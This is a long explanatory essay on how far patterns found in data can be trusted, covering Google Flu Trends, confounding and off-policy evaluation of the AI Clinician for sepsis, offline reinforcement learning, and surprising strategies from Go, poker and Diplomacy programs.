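In November 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, a service that estimated flu levels in the United States from people's Google searches. Its estimates took about a day, while official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took a week or two. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues describe comparing 50 million common searches with the official figures in nine regions, which required fitting 450 million models.

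The team kept the 45 searches that matched best, all of which were about flu or related illnesses and remedies. Searches for "high school basketball" and "oscar nominations", which become popular in the same months as flu, ranked slightly lower. The team then tested the finished model on 42 weeks of data it had set aside. The average correlation with the official figures was 0.97, where 1 would be perfect.

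A new strain of flu arrived in the spring of 2009. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reports that the correlation fell to 0.29 during the first wave. People were searching less for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, which had made up almost half of the searches in the model. They may also search differently when they fall ill in summer. In September, Google released a new version with about 160 search terms, more of them directly about flu. Its correlation for the first wave was 0.95, but its training data included that wave.

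In the winter of 2012–13 Flu Trends overestimated the amount of flu, at one point giving more than double the official figure. According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, it also placed the peak three weeks late. For the 2014–15 season Google introduced a model that learned continuously from the official figures. Google stopped running the public website in August 2015, as it announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*.

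Some coincidences were inevitable among 450 million models, but the result on the 42 unseen weeks makes it unlikely that the whole system was a coincidence. The link between being ill and searching for certain words was probably real but unstable. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) found that adjusting the estimates using the previous three weeks of data would have cut the error in 2012–13 by 80%. *Compressing Search with Language Models* (2024) describes a later method from Google researchers that uses only search data and estimates flu rates at least as well as existing approaches.

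### Checks and what they miss

The easiest check is *held-out data*. Researchers set aside some of the records, search the rest, and then test the hits on the records they set aside. Repeating the test on fresh records would cut the 1,079 hits in the earlier example to about 64 real patterns and 10 false ones, raising the share that is real from 7% to 86%. But held-out records usually come from the same source as the records searched, so a shortcut will pass, as it did in the X-ray study. They also can't reflect changes that haven't happened yet, such as a new strain of flu. And if a researcher keeps adjusting a model until it does well on the held-out records, those records have become part of the search and are no longer an independent test.

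Data from elsewhere can show that a pattern was a local coincidence, as the Indiana X-rays did. But *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) shows that a model can do well on outside data and still be relying on a misleading cue, since that data may contain the same cue. For example, many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the tube that doctors insert to treat them. A model that detects the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet. A pattern that fails on outside data may also still be real, because it may hold in one population and not in another.

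A physical experiment changes one thing and records what follows, so it can distinguish a cause from a correlation. Fa and Culjak argue that anything an agent finds in empirical data should count as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it. That seems too strict for astronomy, where researchers can't experiment on galaxies and must rely on new observations instead. Experiments can also give positive results by chance. If laboratories test 1,000 useless compounds with a false-positive rate of 1%, about ten will appear to work, which is one reason to repeat a successful experiment. Even a result that is consistently repeated applies only to the conditions tested, so a compound that kills bacteria in a dish may not cure a patient.

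In mathematics, a formal proof can rule out coincidence. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A proof covers every case, and a computer can check each step. The computer can't check whether the statement means what people wanted it to mean, or whether its assumptions hold in the world. For example, a proof that no two trains on a timetable will ever need the same platform assumes that the trains run on time, so two trains may still need the same platform when one is late.

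## When can data support an action that nobody has tried?

A pattern can pass every statistical check and still be a poor guide to action. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (2025) describes the hospital records of 35,239 people with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Patients who received antibiotics died more often than those who did not. So did patients who received vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. The likely explanation is that doctors give these drugs sooner to sicker patients, so the higher death rates are not a reason to withhold them.

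### From predicting to acting

Severity is a confounder here because it affects both the treatment and the outcome. Confounding can even reverse a comparison, as in this made-up hospital with 2,000 patients:

| | Received the drug | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 360 of 900 died (40%) | 50 of 100 died (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 5 of 100 died (5%) | 90 of 900 died (10%) |
| Everyone | 365 of 1,000 died (36.5%) | 140 of 1,000 died (14%) |

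The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, but treated patients die more than twice as often overall because most of them were already severely ill. An insurer who only wants to predict deaths can use the bottom row. A doctor deciding whether to give the drug needs the other two rows, because she is planning an *intervention*, a deliberate change to who gets it. If the hospital treated everybody, half the patients would die at the 40% rate and half at the 5% rate, so 22.5% would die overall. If it treated nobody, 30% would die.

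This calculation assumes that the hospital recorded every factor that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival. But a doctor may have noticed that a patient looked grey without recording it. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, point out that no statistical test can confirm that a dataset includes every such factor. Researchers have to ask clinicians who know the disease whether any are missing.

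### Overlap

The calculation also relied on the 100 severely ill patients who went untreated. If the doctors had treated all 1,000, nobody could tell from the records how such patients do without the drug. Records of past decisions contain only the outcomes of the actions people took, so they can support an estimate for an action only if people sometimes took it in similar cases. Statisticians call this condition *overlap*.

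Researchers will find it hard to have both good overlap and a full list of confounders. Ten yes-or-no facts divide patients into 1,024 types, so a database of 20,000 patients would contain about 20 of each. Twenty facts would make more than a million types, and most patients would have no match. Each added fact lowers the risk of missing a confounder but also makes it harder to find a similar patient who received a different treatment.

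### Scoring a strategy on other people's decisions

Off-policy evaluation uses records of people who followed one strategy to estimate how well a new one would do. A common method is *importance weighting*. Suppose doctors gave a high dose to 100 of 1,000 similar patients, and 80 of those 100 survived. To estimate survival if everyone got the high dose, a researcher would assign each of the 100 a weight of 10, since each stands in for ten patients, and the other 900 a weight of zero. The estimated survival rate is 80 × 10 / 1,000, or 80%.

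When treatment has several steps, the weights multiply. Let π_b(a|s) be the chance that doctors choose treatment a for a patient in state s, and π_e(a|s) the chance that the new strategy does. A patient who passed through states s₁, s₂ and so on, and received treatments a₁, a₂ and so on, has the weight

w = [π_e(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × [π_e(a₂|s₂) / π_b(a₂|s₂)] × …

The estimated value of the strategy is the average of w × R over all N patients, where R is a patient's outcome, such as 1 for survival and 0 for death:

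V = (1/N) × Σ wR

Overlap requires π_b to be above zero wherever π_e is, but a π_b that is small can still make the estimate unreliable. Suppose a program recommends a dose at each of five steps, and doctors chose that dose 1% of the time at each step. Only one record in 10^10 will follow the whole plan, so a database of 20,000 patients has about one chance in 500,000 of containing such a record. If it contains none, every weight is zero, and so is the estimated survival rate. If it contains one and that patient survived, he counts as ten billion patients, and the formula gives a survival rate of 500,000, where 1 would mean that everybody lives. These errors would cancel out over a vast number of databases, but a hospital has only one. If doctors had chosen the recommended dose half the time at each step, about 625 of the 20,000 records would follow the plan.

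The data contain more evidence about each individual step, because about 200 patients received the recommended dose at any given step. A program can estimate what each dose does and chain the five estimates together. This works only if the program's description of a patient includes everything about the past that affects the future. Someone who has already had four unusual doses may respond differently to the fifth, and almost none of the 200 patients who received the fifth had received the other four.

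Statisticians have developed steadier estimates. One version divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which keeps the survival rate between 0 and 1 but introduces a bias. If only one record matches, the estimate is that patient's outcome. Other methods predict how patients would respond to treatments they didn't receive, so their estimates depend on those predictions. When Gottesman and colleagues tried such a method on sepsis records, the estimate was so high that it implied no deaths, in a group where 21% of patients died.

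### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known attempt to learn a treatment strategy from patient records. The system, called the AI Clinician, recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, the two main ways to keep blood flowing to a sepsis patient's organs. Doctors vary widely in how much of each they give.

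The developers used records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps, described each step by 48 variables such as age and blood pressure, and grouped similar moments into 750 states. At each step, the program could choose from 25 treatments, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The developers counted how often each treatment moved patients from one state to another, and left out changes seen fewer than five times. The program gained 100 points if a patient survived for 90 days and lost 100 if the patient died. It started with a random strategy and kept switching to the treatment with the highest expected score in each state, until no switch would improve the strategy.

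The developers built 500 versions and kept the one with the best cautious estimate on Boston patients they had set aside. Choosing the highest estimate risks the optimizer's curse, so they tested that version on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. Off-policy evaluation gave it a score of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It would have kept patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%, and given them less fluid. Patients whose actual doses were close to its recommendations had the lowest death rate.

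Taken literally, a score of 84.5 means that fewer than 8% of patients would die, compared with the 16.4% who had died in hospital in those units. Halving deaths from sepsis by adjusting two familiar treatments would have been extraordinary, and the developers noted that all attempts at new treatments over a decade or more had failed.

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had published their warning about such estimates five months earlier. They trained a similar program on similar records. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received the recommended treatment at every step. Those patients had stayed for 3.7 steps on average, compared with 13 for the whole group, so they were not typical. Even a strategy of always choosing the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

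With so few matches, one scoring method ranked a strategy of never treating anybody as the best, because the patients who matched it had been well enough to need no drugs. As in the AI Clinician study, death rates were lowest among patients whose doses were closest to the program's recommendations, but this was also true when the team replaced the recommendations with random doses or no drugs at all. This happened because very sick patients receive very large doses, which are far from almost any recommendation. The team also sorted the same patients into 100 states from different random starting points, and the resulting strategies agreed on the treatment only about 26% of the time.

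Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, examined the doses that such a program would give to individual patients. According to the developers' reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter's team also found that giving no drugs usually outscored the doctors. The developers objected that Jeter's team had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. They agreed that the no-drug strategy scored well only because the method kept the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician couldn't have benefited in the same way because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. That argument is weak because the AI Clinician's doses came from the table of changes between states, while its score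 came from the weighting. The patients who happened to match its doses could still have been unusually healthy.

According to the reply, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, so most individual recommendations had some precedent. But the average stay in the data was about 14 steps, and a plan that doctors followed 5% of the time at each of 14 steps would appear in full about once in 10^18 records. The developers described the program as a proof of concept that was nowhere near ready to direct treatment.

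### What later studies found

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) again used past records, this time to check how often the program recommended four errors that experts considered clearly dangerous, such as leaving very low blood pressure untreated. The program recommended these errors 6% less often than doctors had made them, and a version with added penalties did so 12% less often. Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* and its *AI Clinician XP2*, which planned to enrol 64 participants, are observational studies, so neither randomly assigns patients to treatment with or without the program's advice.

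A large trial has tested the general shift towards vasopressors that the AI Clinician favoured. In *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,000 patients to early vasopressors with little fluid, or to more fluid with vasopressors later. Over 90 days, the median patient in each group spent 76 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs affected 0.6% of the early-vasopressor group and 5.0% of the other group. The trial did not test the AI Clinician's tailoring of doses to each patient, which might still help. But the result makes it unlikely that a general shift towards vasopressors would halve deaths.

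Newer programs have similar problems. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated one on the records of 6,928 patients. Its advice scored better than the doctors' decisions overall, but not in some kinds of complex case, where doctors would most want help. The team then gave six complex cases to 228 physicians. Always following the program's single recommendation would have led to the best treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for those without advice, but the difference could be due to chance. A panel of five sepsis experts had decided which treatments were best. Using a panel is a sensible way to catch bad advice, but it would also have rejected a treatment that worked for reasons no expert would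 accept.

Confounding can also enter through the score used to train a program. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained programs on data from 44,894 Korean stroke patients and scored the programs mainly by how disabled the patients were three months later. One learned strategy seemed to beat the doctors, with a p-value of 0.0002. But facts known before treatment predicted 70% of the variation in disability, so the score mostly reflected how ill people had been on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the predicted part from the score, the apparent gain shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. The subtraction may also remove some of the treatment's real effect, but Rhee estimates that loss at only about a quarter.

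### Why cautious programs avoid unfamiliar treatments

A robot that overrates a way of gripping a mug will try it, drop the mug and lower its estimate. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains a program only on existing records, so the program can't correct itself like this. If four patients did well on a rare dose by luck, the program may recommend that dose to everyone. The error also spreads to earlier steps in a plan, because the program rates each step partly by the highest-rated option at the next one.

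Gottesman and colleagues found that their programs tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so minimal treatment, which had almost no record, looked better than aggressive treatment.

*Conservative* offline methods penalise unfamiliar actions to prevent this. A simple rule might subtract 100/√n percentage points from a treatment's estimated survival rate, where n is the number of similar patients who received it. A treatment with 80% survival among 2,500 patients would drop to 78%, and one with 100% survival among four patients would drop to 50%. Conservative Q-learning, the main method in Rhee's study, applies its penalty during training by lowering the estimates of whichever treatments currently look best and raising those of the treatments doctors chose. A treatment that is rare in the records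 is therefore less likely to keep a high estimate. Some programs go further, such as the one in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), which cannot recommend vasopressors in any state where no patient received them.

These penalties don't remove confounding. A common treatment that looks good because doctors give it to healthier patients will incur almost no penalty. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) therefore treats a method's conservatism as evidence about its statistical behaviour, not as a guarantee that it is safe.

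The more unusual a recommendation is, the less evidence existing data can provide for it. Zhao treats a new strategy's distance from past practice as a sign of how much of the strategy remains untested. Gottesman and colleagues advise against expecting a program to find an amazing treatment "hiding" in the data if no clinician has tried it. Records can better support options that most doctors have dismissed but a minority still use, and overlooked combinations of familiar steps. A treatment that nobody has thought of doesn't appear in the records, so a cautious program will reject it even if it would work.

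### Other sources of evidence

A *simulator* lets a program try an action without risk. The rules of a game provide a perfect simulator, which makes self-play possible. Engineers can simulate a bridge of a new shape because the laws of mechanics have held for many other shapes. Festor and colleagues note that no comparable simulator exists for sepsis. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) describes a language model that tries several doses on a simulated patient before prescribing one, but the accuracy of the simulation limits how good its choice can be.

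A simulator built from hospital records has the same gaps as the records. The AI Clinician's developers simulated patients under the doctors' own decisions and got a death rate of 22.47%, almost exactly the real rate of 22.5%. This is a good sign that the simulator reproduces ordinary care, but it is little evidence of accuracy for doses that the doctors rarely gave, where the simulator would be extrapolating.

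A *causal model* is a description of which things affect which others, and how. Suppose one tap fills a bath at three litres a minute and another at two, and nobody has ever opened both. If the taps have separate supplies, together they will deliver five litres a minute. If they share a narrow pipe, they will deliver less. The measurements of each tap alone are the same in both cases, so predicting the combined flow requires knowledge of the plumbing. Doctors can sometimes predict the effect of a new combination of drugs in this way, but they need to know that the drugs don't interfere with each other and that the mechanism still works at the new doses.

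The most direct evidence comes from a new experiment. Assigning treatments at random breaks the link between severity and treatment, even for aspects of severity that nobody recorded, and guarantees overlap for the options in the trial. Researchers must still assume that later patients will resemble those in the trial and that doctors will carry out the treatment in much the same way. Experiments are also slow. Peake and colleagues needed four years and 51 sites to compare two strategies, whereas a program that chooses from 25 treatments at each of five steps has almost ten million possible sequences. Past records can help researchers decide which few to test. Zhao notes that phone apps can randomise their messages repeatedly, but that doing this with a dangerous drug would be unethical.

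Research on vasopressin, one of the vasopressors, shows how a learned recommendation can lead to such a test. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* used reinforcement learning and recommended adding vasopressin when the dose of another drug, norepinephrine, reached about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Doctors typically waited until 0.37. The estimated reduction in deaths was larger than earlier randomised trials would suggest, so *ABC's of AI* advises caution. A randomised trial called VASSPR compares starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 with starting it at 0.4. This would show whether starting earlier helps, but not whether 0.20 is the best point.

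VASSPR's designers chose both thresholds from within current practice, according to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*. Randomising patients is easier to justify when some doctors already use each option. For a treatment that no doctor has used, researchers would need another reason to expect it to be safe, perhaps a known mechanism or animal experiments, and would then usually start with a staged trial in a few people.

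## What strategies have machines found in games?

A program can simulate a game exactly from its rules, so it can try moves that no person would play and see who wins. This is why many of the best-known surprises from AI come from games, especially Go.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo used neural networks to select which of the many continuations to examine.

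The *policy network* suggests moves. The developers trained it on 30 million positions from an internet Go server, and it learned to predict an expert's next move correctly 57% of the time. They then improved a copy with reinforcement learning by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

The *value network* estimates who is winning. When the developers trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same winner. So they trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network played against itself.

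A *tree search* combines the two. It runs many simulations from the current position, and at each step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest total of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that used the move, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is how many times the search has tried the move. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast game played to the end. It then uses that score to update Q for every move in that simulation. When the simulations end, AlphaGo plays the move that the search tried most often.

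The search can lead AlphaGo to play a move that the policy network considers unlikely. Suppose Q runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, starts at 0 for an untried move, and u is exactly P / (1 + N). The policy network gives a standard move a probability of 40% and an odd move 1%. The search tries the standard move first, but every simulation scores it at −0.05. After six tries, its total, Q + u, has dropped to 0.007, below the odd move's 0.01, so the search tries the odd move. If that move scores 0.1, the search will keep returning to it and AlphaGo will play it. But if the standard move had scored 0.05, this simplified search would never have tried the odd one. The real formula also raises the bonus for rarely tried moves as the search continues, which makes the search more likely to try them.

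AlphaGo played better when its search was guided by the original policy network, which imitated people, than by a stronger copy trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while the copy concentrated on one. AlphaGo therefore looked mainly at moves a person might play, but evaluated them largely by what had won in self-play.

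### Move 37

An updated version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. In the second game, Lee placed a stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. AlphaGo replied with Move 37, a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone on the side nearer the centre. A shoulder hit builds influence in the centre but lets the opponent take territory along the edge. The further the stone is from the edge, the more territory the opponent gets.

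AlphaGo played its stone on the fifth line. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver, who led the project, says that players learn from a very young age to use this move only on the third or fourth line. Some people watching thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

Move 37 was a good move, but it did not decide the game. DeepMind calls it pivotal and says it upended centuries of traditional wisdom. However, KataGo, a stronger program that learned by self-play, evaluates the game almost the same before Move 37 as a few moves later. It also rates several other moves about as highly, and rates Lee's reply as good.

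KataGo's policy network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, whereas AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Finding the move therefore doesn't require an enormous calculation. The possible continuations are fairly simple, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting shapes will be useful 50 or 100 moves later. A program that had practised against itself evaluated such shapes differently from the way professionals had learned to.

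Silver describes Move 37 as outside human knowledge of the game. It is better classed as a move that players knew of but dismissed, because they had a rule against shoulder hits on the fifth line. The first reactions suggest that experts could not recognise the move's value, but nobody asked them to predict the result before the game continued, and those who doubted that the move would win the game were not far wrong. People can also find moves this unlikely. Google credits Lee's only win to his own one-in-10,000 move.

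Some of AlphaGo's other strange moves came from its objective. It maximised the chance of winning and ignored the margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Human players often treat a large lead as protection against later mistakes. AlphaGo may have been making a win safer when it gave up points late in the second game, which commentators thought was a blunder.

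### Learning without human games

AlphaGo began by imitating people, which might have limited what it could discover. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that avoided this possible limit. It was given only the rules and began by playing random moves.

AlphaGo Zero used a single network to suggest moves and predict the winner. For every move in a practice game, it ran a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. The network then learned to predict the search's choices and the game's winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, which produced better games to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

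Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute AlphaGo Zero's strength to no longer being constrained by human knowledge. Its 100–0 score against an earlier version is weak evidence for this because the new program also had a better network design. Two changes to the design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. A fairer test compared two networks of the same design, one trained on human games and the other by self-play. The network trained on human games was better at predicting human moves, but the self-play network was beating it within 24 hours of training.

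During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered on its own several *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that Go players have refined over centuries. After 47 hours, it most often played one that professionals also use often, but it later switched to a variation that was new to them. It learned surprisingly late about *ladders*, long chases across the board that human beginners learn in their first lessons.

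The rediscoveries suggest that much of what people believed about Go was right, since a program with no access to human games reached the same conclusions. The new variations, which no one had thought of, were short sequences in a familiar part of the board, so experts could examine them. Silver says top players now use them.

### Very large bets in poker

In no-limit Texas hold'em, players can't see each other's cards and may bet all their chips. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that their program Libratus beat four top professionals in 2017 over 120,000 hands of the two-player game. Libratus had not learned from human games.

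Libratus played practice hands against itself and kept a running total, called *regret*, of how much better each action would have done than its usual choice. It then chose actions with high regret more often. Over many hands, the average regret approaches zero, so the program can gain little by changing any one action. The full game has about 10^161 decision points, so Libratus practised on a simplified version that grouped similar hands and bets. During a real hand, it worked out the later rounds in more detail.

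Noam Brown, one of the developers of the poker program Libratus, told an interviewer that players usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held only $100 or $200. Professionals with the second-best possible hand would sit for five minutes wondering whether it was bluffing.

A simplified case shows why such a bet can work. Suppose the pot is P and a player bets b, either with a hand that is sure to win or as a bluff that is sure to lose if the opponent calls. A call wins P + b against a bluff and loses b otherwise, so the opponent gains nothing on average by calling if the share of bluffs is

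b / (P + 2b)

With a pot of $100 and a bet of $100, bluffs can make up one-third of the player's bets, or 50 bluffs for every 100 winning hands. With a bet of $10,000, they can make up almost one-half, or 99 for every 100. A larger bet lets the player bluff much more often without giving the opponent a profitable reply. The player has to balance bluffs with winning hands, because opponents will soon stop calling someone who makes huge bets only with winning hands.

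Brown says top players had long ignored these bets because they associated them with bad players, who went all in for no reason. The professionals had also lacked a way to calculate when to bet so much and how often to bluff. After the match, some said they would use such bets more.

### Unusual openings in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players control the European powers before the First World War and write their orders in secret. A player usually needs allies to do well. In the *no-press* version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

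In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that won't lose on average to any opponent. But self-play alone is not enough for cooperating with people, because cooperation also depends on shared conventions, and a program that has only played against copies of itself may develop conventions that people don't use. For example, a program called DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly in the full game unless the other players were copies of itself.

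Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, addressed this by training their program Diplodocus to raise

expected score − λD

where D measures how far its choices are from those of a model that imitates people, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With a large λ the program plays much like a person, and with a small one it mostly pursues points. When Diplodocus planned a move, it assumed that the players had a range of λ values, but it used a small one for itself. It could therefore expect fairly human behaviour from the others without being so human in its own play.

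Two versions of the program played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one version and six people, all anonymous. Both versions averaged higher scores than every person who played more than two games.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player, described to Dharna and colleagues how the AI Diplodocus played the game. Germany usually relies on armies, but Diplodocus built mainly fleets and attacked Scandinavia. Fleets can't defend Germany's western border, so the plan would fail if France invaded. Most players controlling France didn't invade, because they thought a Germany full of fleets was no threat to them. In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its entire homeland, which meant it couldn't build new units. It later recaptured the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

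Zijlstra now fights harder for safe regions such as Scandinavia, and seeks an early alliance with France when he plays Germany. He suspects that copying Diplodocus would raise his average score, but he still doesn't use the full opening. He says experienced players learn to wait and see who is friendly, which gives more consistent results, and he hates the idea of throwing away a game he could have done well in.

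These two views are consistent. Suppose a cautious opening earns 25% of the points in every game, while a bold one earns 60% in half of the games and nothing in the rest. The bold opening averages more, 30%, so a program trained to raise its expected score will choose it. A person who needs 20% from the last game of a tournament should choose the cautious one. The fleet opening also relied on what French players believed about fleets, so it might stop working once they had seen it a few times.

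Zijlstra says that experience trains people out of committing themselves so early, so players had dismissed the German opening. The English evacuation is harder to classify. Every player knows that units can leave home, but they may never have thought of planning to give up the whole country and return later, though one game is too little evidence to tell.

Even if a strategy is new to people today, they may soon be able to find it themselves. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2022 program called M-FOS, which learned to play a game where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. It discovered *extortion*, a way of making cooperation worthwhile for the opponent while keeping the larger share of the gains. Theorists had identified this strategy only about a decade earlier, so if they had been slower, the program would have found it first.

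### Where game-playing programs fail

Games have exact rules and a clear score, and developers can run as many trials as their computing power allows. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, about 41 times the number of professional games that Beheim collected from four centuries. A government can't test a tax policy that many times. A win at Go is also exactly what the developers wanted, whereas in many video games the score is only a rough guide to good play.

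Even with these advantages, strong programs have weaknesses. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) reports that people have found Go positions in which a top program loses easily but a relative newcomer would win. Human professionals can still sometimes outcalculate the best Go programs in sharp tactical fights.

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) distinguishes a champion, who can win from the normal starting position, from an expert, who can find the best move in any legal position. A champion can steer the game towards familiar positions and avoid the ones it plays badly. Programs, like people, can dismiss good options. In an example from the paper, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, had a forced checkmate in five moves but failed to find it after examining more than a million positions, because its policy network kept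 directing the search to other moves. A traditional chess program would typically find the checkmate almost instantly.

In some games, self-play makes little progress. Zhou and Riis (*Machine Learning*, 2026) studied Nim. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can calculate the winning move by writing each heap as a sum of different powers of two. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 become 2 + 1, 4 + 1 and 4 + 2. Each power appears an even number of times, so the player about to move will lose against perfect play.

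Zhou and Riis trained programs in the style of AlphaGo Zero on Nim. With five heaps, the value network learned to identify the winner in about 90% of positions. With six heaps it was right just over 60% of the time, and with seven it did little better than chance.

Part of a Nim position gives no information about who is winning. In a game with heaps of 3, 5 and 6, for example, seeing only the 3 and the 5 doesn't show which player is ahead. In Go, half a board usually gives some idea of who is ahead, so a network can start with a rough judgement and improve it. In Nim a rough judgement is almost worthless, so the search gets no useful guidance and the network learns little from its practice games.

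The experiment used small networks and at most 100 simulations per move, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600. Seven-heap Nim has only 645,120 positions, so an ordinary program could solve it by checking them all. The failure also depends on what information the network receives. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* describes a version that is also given the previous position, which makes the winning rule much easier to learn. In the university's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, Riis concludes only that impressive performance doesn't prove a system has learned the underlying principle.

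### Did superhuman chess reveal any secrets?

Chess programs have been better than the best people for many years, yet they have not found an opening that wins by force or an attack that nobody can stop. They control the centre, protect the king and win pieces, as people do, but more reliably. Human players have learned to advance their edge pawns a little more often and to worry less about sacrificing a pawn to restrict an opponent. Accuracy in world championship games has improved gradually, with no jump when strong programs arrived. Some people conclude that a far more intelligent machine would mostly do familiar things better.

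AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, taught itself chess and independently arrived at common human openings and ideas about king safety (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). In 1,000 games against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, it won 155, lost six and drew 839. The many draws suggest that there may be no undiscovered strategy that guarantees a win.

AlphaZero differed from people in how much it valued its pieces, and would give some up early for an advantage that appeared only much later. Chess players have always known about sacrifices, so this was a difference of degree. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, it sometimes moved its king to the centre of the board. Yoshiharu Habu, one of the greatest shogi players, says this goes against shogi theory and seems dangerous, so it was another option that people had dismissed.

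But changes in human play are a poor measure of what the machines discovered, because they also depend on how much people can absorb. A strategy in the full sense covers every position. Grandmasters may find each of a program's moves sensible, yet none could reproduce its judgement over a whole game. The accuracy figures are also limited, because they measure how much players lose by departing from a program's preferred moves. Players could change their style completely without changing those figures much.

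Larger games may have more left for machines to discover. Noughts and crosses is so small that people already know how to play it perfectly, and machines can add nothing. In chess, machines found adjustments, and in Go they found new corner sequences that replaced some old ones. However, three games are weak evidence of a trend, and size alone is a bad guide. Nim with 50 heaps has more than 10^79 positions, but one rule that a mathematician published in 1901 gives perfect play for all of them. In Go, the new openings usually gain only a small advantage, which matters a great deal between top programs but much less between people, who tend to make larger mistakes later in the game.

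## Were AI's results in mathematics and design beyond human imagination?

A Go program can win without anyone understanding why its moves work, but a mathematical proof has to justify every step. Mathematicians can therefore trace the ideas in an AI's proof and judge how close people had come to them. In 2026 AI models settled several famous problems, and some people who had worked on them explained what they had missed.

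### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Five points allow at most seven such pairs. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

The Understanding AI article *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* explains that a finer grid does better. If the spacing is 1/5, the point three steps across and four steps up is exactly one unit away, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point far from the edge then has 12 neighbours at distance one. With a spacing of 1/√65 it has 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². But a finer grid needs more points to cover the same area, and points near the edge have fewer neighbours. On a 16 by 16 grid, a spacing of 1/5 gives 976 pairs at distance one, while 1/√65 gives only 912.

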